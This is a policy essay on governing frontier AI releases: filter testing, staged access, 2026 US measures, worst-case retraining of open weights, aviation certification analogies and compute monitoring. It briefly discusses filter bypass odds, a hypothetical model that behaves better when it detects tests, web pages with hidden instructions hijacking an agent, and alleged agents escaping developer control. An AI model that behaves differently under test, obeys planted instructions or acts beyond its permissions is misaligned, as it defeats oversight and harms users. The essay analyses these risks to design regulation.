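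Failing to find a working attack is limited evidence that a model's filters are secure. Suppose testers try 3,000 independent attacks on Heron's filters and none works. A filter that lets through one attack in 1,000 would still pass this test 5% of the time, and someone who attacked it 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

How much this weakness matters depends on the form of access. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, each account gives an attacker only about a 1% chance, and the attacker needs about 70 accounts for an even chance. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires proof of identity, but not if it requires only an email address. The authority should test the account checks as well as the filters. It should also ask how quickly the developer can find and repair a bypass, because once someone publishes a working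 one, anyone can use it on the first attempt.

### Claude Mythos Preview and access in stages

Staged access means giving a model to a few outside users first and to more as evidence comes in. The best-known case is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to help them look for flaws in their software.

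The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held it back to give the software industry time to prepare before other developers had similar models, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic still published a 244-page account of its tests, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Outsiders can therefore examine a developer's evidence before the public gets the model.

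With Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic varied the safeguards according to who was using the models, instead of only limiting how many people could use them.

Staged access gives defenders a head start, but how long they need depends on how fast they fix flaws. If Heron can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and its first users fix 100 a week, 600 remain after four weeks. An authority should therefore tie the next stage to the share of flaws fixed, or to some other result, rather than to a date.

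A trial with selected partners is poor evidence about misuse, because banks and software companies have little reason to attack the safeguards. The trial also gives partners an advantage over competitors who have to wait, and anyone who steals a partner's password gets a version of the model with weaker filters. The developer should have to make a separate safety case each time it widens access. It would need one for Heron's forty clients before October and another for the general public before November, which could include what it had learned from the clients.

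### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. NIST presented the results as a basis for voluntary improvements, not for refusing a release.

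Meanwhile, the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump backed away from a draft order that would have had companies submit models 90 days before release. On June 2 he signed a version that reduced this to 30 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

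The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a voluntary procedure. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

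Under the order, the 30-day review comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. For Heron, the review would take place in September, before the forty clients get access. However, the tests cover only hacking, so a model could be very good at designing biological weapons and still not count as covered under the order.

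The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing them. This does not ban such requirements, because agencies keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### One binding directive and one request

Commerce's directive of June 12 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its legal basis was most likely a 2018 law on export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often done this for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. The directive covered every foreign national anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic.

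On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Four days later, the Commerce Secretary withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview on the same day as the partial permission for Mythos 5. The government had approved each of the about 20 companies that got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

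OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios, for *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later.

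No published order required OpenAI to limit its customers. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks after the government forced its main rival's models off the market, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. A request from a government with that power can have much the same effect as a requirement, without the written reasons or right of appeal that a law could provide.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

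On August 4, White House officials showed companies the framework the June order had called for. They didn't publish it or let attendees photograph it, and companies later had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from people at the meeting. Sources told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies take part in a review of up to 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release.

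The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that this touches on internal use, which many earlier proposals neglected. But the restriction would come late for a nearly finished model. Heron's employees would have been using the model since August when they lost access in September.

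In late September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US officials had tested them. AISI had typically tested models before release, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request may have protected sensitive information, but it also meant that one fewer experienced team could look for mistakes before the models came out on September 22.

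A week later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord set no dates, but the companies accepted some on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

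| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | CAISI's new testing agreements | Companies that chose to sign |
| June 2 | Executive order | Federal agencies, but not developers |
| June 12 | Commerce directive | Anthropic, by law |
| June 26 | Limit of about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 | Nobody formally, but OpenAI complied |
| August 4 | Review framework | Nobody |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies, "morally" |
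| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | The same companies, with no known penalty |

Only one measure in the table clearly forced a developer to act, and it came after a release. The government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before the release and hadn't stopped it.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the voluntary approach as a way to learn about dangerous models early without slowing the industry. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that seeing models early may help officials find vulnerabilities and likely abuses sooner. Some officials defend the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said of the accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility",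 as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Critics disagree about whether the government has too much power or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described the August plan as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, complained that the public can't rely on a rulebook that only the companies have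 seen.

Thierer's description fits the treatment of GPT-5.6 rather well, but not the text of the order, which allows a developer to decline. McGuire's complaint is also justified, because a developer willing to risk the government's displeasure could skip the review. An informal process can treat cooperating companies arbitrarily and still be unable to compel the others.

A law that sets out the grounds for refusal, the procedure and a right of appeal would remedy both problems. Anthropic asked for roughly this when it objected to the June directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

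Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify than keeping the tests secret. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could use the testers' methods. Publishing the deadlines, who decides, and what happens after a bad result creates neither risk. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that supports new technology, made the same distinction in Mitchell (2026), *SCOOP*.

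The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to the best models is valuable and outsiders can't tell why one company gets it and another doesn't.

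### How a release gate fails

If officials can review a model but can't block its release, they can only try to persuade the developer to delay. They succeeded with GPT-5.6, but a developer that is close to bankruptcy or competing closely with rivals has the strongest reason to ignore them. The Commerce Department's export powers concern foreigners' access, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

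If the authority has a deadline, some models may be released without a thorough review. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months and the authority can carry out two thorough reviews a month. It receives 2.5 models a month, so if every model may go ahead after 30 days, one in five gets through without a thorough review. The problem is worse when companies release models on the same day, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September. The authority could hire more testers, or start the 30 days only when it has a complete application and a free team. But it could then delay a model indefinitely by putting off the start, so the law should limit that wait too and require written reasons for extending it.

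A developer can also change the model after the review. Testing a nearly finished version reduces this problem but leaves less time to fix what the testers find. Even with the same weights, a weaker filter or a new tool can make a model more dangerous. The authority should therefore record a digital fingerprint of the weights, together with the filters, tools and usage limits it tested, and approve only that combination.

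Failures are hardest to detect in a model that can identify tests. Suppose Heron breaks its instructions in 10% of the tasks it identifies as real and 1% of those it identifies as possible tests. If it identifies 80% of test tasks as possible tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, little more than a quarter of the true rate. More tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The authority can compare the results with records of internal use and with the first weeks of a small trial, where the tasks are real. If Heron behaves noticeably worse there, the developer shouldn't widen access.

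Outside auditors could help with some of these failures by checking that the released version matches the reviewed one. Under the accord, however, the companies hire their own auditors, who assess the companies' controls. That is useful, but the auditors don't decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Publishing weights is a separate decision

The protections that justify approving a hosted service don't cover downloaded copies, so before publishing a model's weights, the developer has to show that the model is acceptably safe without those protections.

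Because people will retrain a model once its weights are public, testing only the developer's version isn't enough. In a worst-case test, evaluators retrain a copy themselves before publication. They train it to stop refusing harmful requests, as testers may do with a checkpoint, but they also train it further on a dangerous skill. Then they compare its best results with a fixed danger level and with those of models people can already download.

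OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They rewarded the larger version, which has about 117 billion weights, for complying with harmful requests until it refused close to 0% of them. To increase its biological ability, they trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats. To improve its hacking, they trained it on exercises that required breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden string of text.

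The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both biology and hacking. It may have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but not substantially more. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

The study is good evidence of what a skilled attacker could have done at the time, since few attackers have OpenAI's computing power or experience. It is weaker evidence about the future, because copies of the weights will still exist when somebody invents a better way to retrain the model. The study also covered only two kinds of danger, and its reassuring result applies only to the model it tested. Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in hacking, would presumably fail the same test even without retraining.

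Evaluators who retrain a model to test the worst case create the kind of model they are worried about. The retrained copy needs at least as much security as the original weights, and evaluators should delete it after the test. An authority that lets each developer design its own worst-case test should set a minimum budget for retraining. Otherwise a company could retrain the model for only a few hours and report that it had stayed harmless.

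Some safeguards can survive the publication of weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information included in a request. It would also be hard to remove hacking skill without removing much of a model's ability to program. A developer has to filter the data before pre-training, so one that hopes to publish Heron's weights in December should plan for it in February.

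### Marginal risk and the benefits of openness

Marginal risk is the harm that publishing a model adds to what people could do anyway with existing models, search engines or textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that for most kinds of misuse researchers hadn't yet measured it properly. Suppose attackers succeed in 4% of attempts with an existing open model and would succeed in 5% with Heron. In 1,000 attempts, publishing Heron would add ten successful attacks to the 40 that would have happened anyway, so counting all 50 against Heron would exaggerate the danger.

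Marginal risk has to be judged against models that attackers can use. A closed model with the same ability isn't a fair baseline if its filters and account checks stop most misuse. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 therefore helps to show how capable gpt-oss was, while its comparison with other open-weight models is relevant to marginal risk.

A rule based only on marginal risk would also allow the danger to grow in small steps. If each new open model is allowed to raise attackers' success rate by 5% of its current value, ten releases can raise it from 4% to 6.5%. An authority should therefore combine the marginal-risk rule with a fixed ceiling on total risk.

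Publishing weights has large benefits. Researchers can study how a model works internally, and companies can adapt it cheaply or run it without sending private data to a developer. Users also don't depend on the developer or its government. When Fable 5 went offline in June, a hospital running a published model on its own computers would have been unaffected. But this independence also means that people can keep running a dangerous model after there is broad agreement that it should be stopped.

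In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act, but not restrict the weights yet. That was reasonable for the models of the time. The case for requiring developers to show safety before publishing weights has become stronger since closed models began to break into well-defended networks, because open models may become able to do the same.

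### Why the US framework leaves out open-weight models

The August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. According to Mitchell, officials told companies that the framework might cover these models later.

There is a practical argument for the exclusion. The open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have no reason to submit them to a voluntary American review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two such models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If strong foreign models are available anyway, releasing an American one adds less risk, and withholding it might only send users to the foreign ones.

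Some developers of open models dislike the exclusion for a different reason. Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models if those seem to have the government's approval. Other companies could benefit from it because they face fewer obstacles while trying to catch up.

The argument about foreign models supports comparing American open-weight models with them, but not exempting all open-weight models. An American developer could publish the weights of the world's most capable model, well ahead of any Chinese one, and the framework wouldn't cover it. Yet the developer of an equally capable hosted model would be expected to offer it for review, even though it could withdraw the model the same day. Under the reversibility principle, published weights should face the stricter requirements.

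A requirement to get approval before publishing weights could still exempt most open models. It could apply only to a model that is clearly more capable than any other open model, or that comes near a fixed danger level in a worst-case test. Before publishing the weights, the developer of such a model would offer it as a hosted service for a few months, submit the worst-case results and wait for explicit approval. Smaller developers would need only to submit a short notice comparing their model with those already available. How often any developer had to do more would depend on how capable the world's other open models were.

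## After approval: new versions and many copies, as aviation handles them

Approval of Heron would cover the weights, filters, tools and usage limits that the authority examined, all of which may change within weeks. The developer retrains the model in response to complaints, and customers fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data. New tools let it act on more systems, and thousands of copies run at once with different instructions. The authority would never finish if it had to review every change, but if it reviewed none, its approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

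Aviation regulators have long had to oversee designs that are changed and copied after approval. An airliner design can stay in production for half a century while its maker alters it, airlines modify it and factories build thousands of copies.

### Three certificates and a permit to experiment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, the factory and the individual aircraft separately, under eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*.

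A type certificate approves a design. The company submits drawings, test reports and calculations, and the FAA must find that the design meets its safety standards and has no feature that makes the aircraft unsafe. If the standards don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The certificate includes operating limits and normally doesn't expire.

A production certificate approves the company's system for building that design. The company must show how it controls suppliers, inspects parts, flight-tests each aircraft and follows up faults that appear in service. It must also tell the FAA immediately about any change that may affect the product's safety. The underlying statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, calls the product "a duplicate" of the approved aircraft.

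An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. A new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate gets its airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect it. If the maker has no production certificate, the FAA has to inspect each aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 in flight because workers hadn't put back four bolts. Approving the design could not have prevented that assembly error at the factory.

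A maker needs flight tests to get a type certificate, so the FAA issues experimental certificates that let prototypes fly. The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, the number of flights or the time needed, and the area where the flights will take place. A certificate for research lasts up to three years. A new type of aircraft must normally have flown for at least 50 hours before its manufacturer can use it for sales demonstrations. A similar minimum for Heron would require some weeks of monitored internal use before the forty clients got their preview.

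### When a change needs new approval

Under Part 21, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects safety. The company can approve minor changes by a method agreed with the FAA, without sending in the data first. Any other change is major, and the company must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards. If a change would require the FAA to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the company needs a new type certificate. Anyone other than the certificate holder needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change.

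The company must also find out which edition of the safety standards applies. A changed design normally has to meet the latest edition, but it may be allowed to meet an older one if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. In deciding this, the FAA has to consider the change together with all relevant earlier changes. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

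These tests seem well suited to AI because they cover both small changes that add up and old assumptions that no longer hold. But they didn't prevent the worst recent failure of aircraft certification.

### How software on the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 got its first type certificate in 1967. In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending that certificate. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, and Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail.

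Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and conditions that airline flights rarely encounter, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots had trouble near a stall at lower speeds, managers approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recounts that about three hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it.

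Boeing didn't keep its safety assessments up to date as the software changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some of the documents never described MCAS's expansion to low speeds. MCAS also relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was unchanged from the previous 737, and the rules covered only changed parts and the parts they affected, not old parts that could affect new ones.

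The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from the sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It initially kept approval of the main safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before certification. The international team blamed the FAA's limited involvement and shortage of experienced engineers rather than delegation itself. It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checking.

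Boeing had a reason to make the change look small. In 2013 its staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff watched MCAS working in flight tests. A draft FAA review found no breach of the rules, and the international team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed designs. But the team also concluded that the rule dealt poorly with cumulative effects. Stricter enforcement of it might therefore not have been enough.

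### What changed after the crashes

The MAX was grounded for 20 months, and the FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Transportation Department's inspector general, according to *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* (Shepardson, 2021). Boeing changed MCAS to use two sensors, and an independent board of experts evaluated the redesign. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. It also stops the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical systems until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Since 2024, most holders of production certificates have needed a formal system for finding and reducing hazards.

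Other weaknesses lasted longer. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The international team had recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the company shows otherwise, and giving more weight to software changes. In June 2026 the regulation still had the same test for a significant change as before the crashes.

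### Identical weights, different permissions

| Aviation | Equivalent for Heron | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Approval of the weights, filters, tools and usage limits | Developers change these much more often than a maker changes an aircraft |
| Production certificate | Approval of the developer's system for testing, updating and running the model | Copying weights is easy, so the system mainly has to control changes |
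| Airworthiness certificate | Clearance for one customer's setup | The weights are the same in every copy, but permissions and settings aren't |
| Experimental certificate | Permission for a limited trial | A prototype can't leave its test area unnoticed, but Heron might |

Comparing digital fingerprints quickly shows whether a copy of Heron has the approved weights, so copies don't need to be checked for manufacturing defects as aircraft do. Inspection should focus on what each copy is allowed to do, since one may suggest recipes while another manages a hospital's servers. An authority can't certify millions of setups individually, but it could define a few levels of permission, let the developer assign customers to them, and require separate clearance for anything beyond the highest level.

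Identical copies also tend to fail together. If each of 10,000 aircraft has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault on any day, the fleet averages one fault a day. If 10,000 copies of Heron share a flaw that a new kind of web page triggers once in 10,000 days, the average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 happen at once. The authority should therefore ask how many copies the same event could affect, as well as how often a single copy fails.

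A developer can fix every hosted copy of a model within hours, whereas mechanics have to modify aircraft one at a time. But a bad update reaches every hosted copy just as fast, and once weights are published, the developer can't update the copies other people have downloaded.

A model can also become less safe without changing, for example when someone publishes a way around its filters. A type certificate without an expiry date is therefore a poor template. Heron's approval could lapse after a year unless the developer repeats the tests with the latest attacks.

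### Three changes to Heron

Suppose the authority approved Heron for public use on three written assumptions: every request passes through the developer's filters, no copy works for more than an hour without a person checking it, and Heron can read websites but can't log in to anything. In tests, Heron answered 10 of 10,000 harmful requests.

In December the developer retrains Heron briefly to make its answers shorter. The new version answers 13 of the harmful requests, and all three assumptions still hold. This is a minor change, so the developer can run its own tests, file the results with the new fingerprint and go ahead. But suppose three more monthly updates raise the number to 16, 19 and 22. None of the four updates raises the number by more than 30%, yet together they more than double it. The authority must always compare a new version with the last one it reviewed, and should require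 a fresh review once the number has doubled. The March version would therefore need a review, even if the March update itself was trivial.

A company that makes software for hospitals then fine-tunes Heron on medical notes. In aviation, an outsider making a major change would have to apply for its own certificate. Fine-tuning can be a major change. OpenAI, for example, retrained gpt-oss to stop it from refusing harmful requests. But thousands of customers may fine-tune Heron, and few could judge the result. It makes more sense for the authority to review the developer's fine-tuning service once. The developer would keep its filters around every customer's version and test each version automatically before it goes live. If the hospital version passes, it needs no review of its own unless the company wants the filters off for questions about dangerous viruses, since the authority's review assumed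 they would stay on.

Finally, the developer offers an upgrade that lets Heron log in to customers' accounts and work alone for a whole day. The weights are the same, so the fingerprint still matches, and the score on harmful requests may not change. But the upgrade needs a new review before any customer gets it, because two of the three assumptions fail. It resembles the expansion of MCAS, which gave existing software more power in more situations.

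The review should include old parts that the upgrade depends on. Suppose Heron has a filter that catches most web pages with hidden instructions for AI models. When Heron could only read, a page that got past the filter might have led it to give a bad answer. Now such a page might lead it to empty a bank account. Like the sensor on the 737, the filter hasn't changed, but far more depends on it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

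A production certificate saves the FAA work because the agency is approving how a company operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and would make the company, rather than the model, the main target of regulation. Their sample rule applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a developer might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it trains, stores or offers, and on how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk.

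Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that it is hard to decide what counts as a new model when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing ones. Under their rule, no legal duty would depend on the answer. The rule could also cover dangers that no single model poses. For example, a developer might have a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

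This approach would have helped with MCAS. A regular report on the flight-control software's capabilities would have had to include the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, whatever Boeing called the system. The duty to disclose decisions between reports is weaker, because the company itself judges whether a change is substantial, and Boeing's staff had reasons to play down the change to MCAS.

A production certificate also depends on an approved design. It lists the models the company may build, and inspectors can compare each aircraft with a design that the FAA has already found safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what their rule would demand, from disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. If it demanded only disclosure and good procedures, a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*,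 from Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that none of the existing laws and proposals requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

The spending threshold spares small companies, but it also exempts a developer that has a dangerous model and spends less than the threshold, and it doesn't cover people who modify published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread beyond the leading companies and say they have no very good answer to this. They are less worried that a developer might split itself up to stay under $1 billion, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

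Who supervises the company matters too. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a plan for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, and that critics say industry would capture it. Government regulators can be captured too. The House committee's staff blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing.

For a model that changes every week, the authority could approve the developer's system for managing changes and let the developer make minor ones without review. The authority would still decide on new generations of models, weight release and any change that breaks a written assumption. A developer caught passing off a major change as minor would have to submit every update for review, much as an aircraft maker without a production certificate must have each aircraft inspected.

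## Finding out whether a rule is being broken

An authority can punish a developer for passing off a major change as minor only if it finds out. How likely it is to find out depends on the step, since some steps leave traces that anybody can see and others take place entirely on the developer's own computers.

### What outsiders can see

| Step | What outsiders can see without the developer's help | What they can't see |
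|---|---|---|
| Large training run | The data centre, its power use and many of its chip purchases | What the chips are computing |
| Tests and halts during the run | Almost nothing | Whether the developer ran the tests or ignored a bad result |
| Internal use | Damage to other people's systems | Which agents are running, and with what permissions |
| External release | The service | Whether the weights and filters are the approved ones |
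| Weight release | The weights themselves | Who has already copied them |

Internal use is the hardest to observe. Outsiders usually learn about it only when a model damages something of theirs, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. It also says that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, so four months later outsiders still couldn't be sure which company had told the other.

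Unlike a release without approval, a quiet change to an approved service isn't obvious, but testers can look for one by buying access as ordinary customers. Suppose Heron answered 10 of 10,000 harmful requests when the authority approved it, and the developer later weakened the filter so that Heron answers 50 of 10,000. Testers who send 2,000 such requests should now get about ten answers instead of two. If they raise an alarm at six or more answers, they will catch this change 93% of the time, and they will raise a false alarm 2% of the time when the filter hasn't changed.

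Anyone can download published weights and compare them with the approved version, so someone will almost certainly notice if a developer breaks the rule. But by then nobody can recall the copies.

### How many chips a run needs

The more chips and power a training run needs, the more visible it is. The number of chips is the run's total FLOP divided by what one chip can do in the time available. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 32,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so 32,000 would draw about 42 MW.

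Newer chips need far less power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, assumes in its cost estimates that Nvidia's B200 runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. The table assumes that each B200 draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power | B200s for 90 days | Power |
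|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 42 MW | 5,700 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW | 570 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | 57 | 0.1 MW |

Heron's pre-training, spread over the four months from March to June, would take about 2,500 B200s and 5 MW.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 MW, because they need unusually large cooling equipment. One automated classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. At 1 MW the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. But if the owner hides the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected.

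A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s is therefore only just large enough for a satellite to detect, and Heron's run is too small. This limit matters less for today's leading developers, who build far larger data centres and announce them. The authority instead has to find out what their chips are doing.

### Reports from sellers and cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who its customers are, how many chips each one rents and for how long. If Heron's developer rented 2,500 B200s for four months without notifying the authority, the provider's bills would show that the developer had enough computing power for the run, but not whether it used the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one.

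Belfield describes how, by 2024, US companies had to tell the government about large data centres, frontier training runs and large jobs for foreign cloud customers. Those duties came from a presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Export controls have since reintroduced similar checks for a different purpose. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, which could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 38 days but would need just over a year for 10²⁵. The rule counts linked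 data centres together, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by dividing its work between them.

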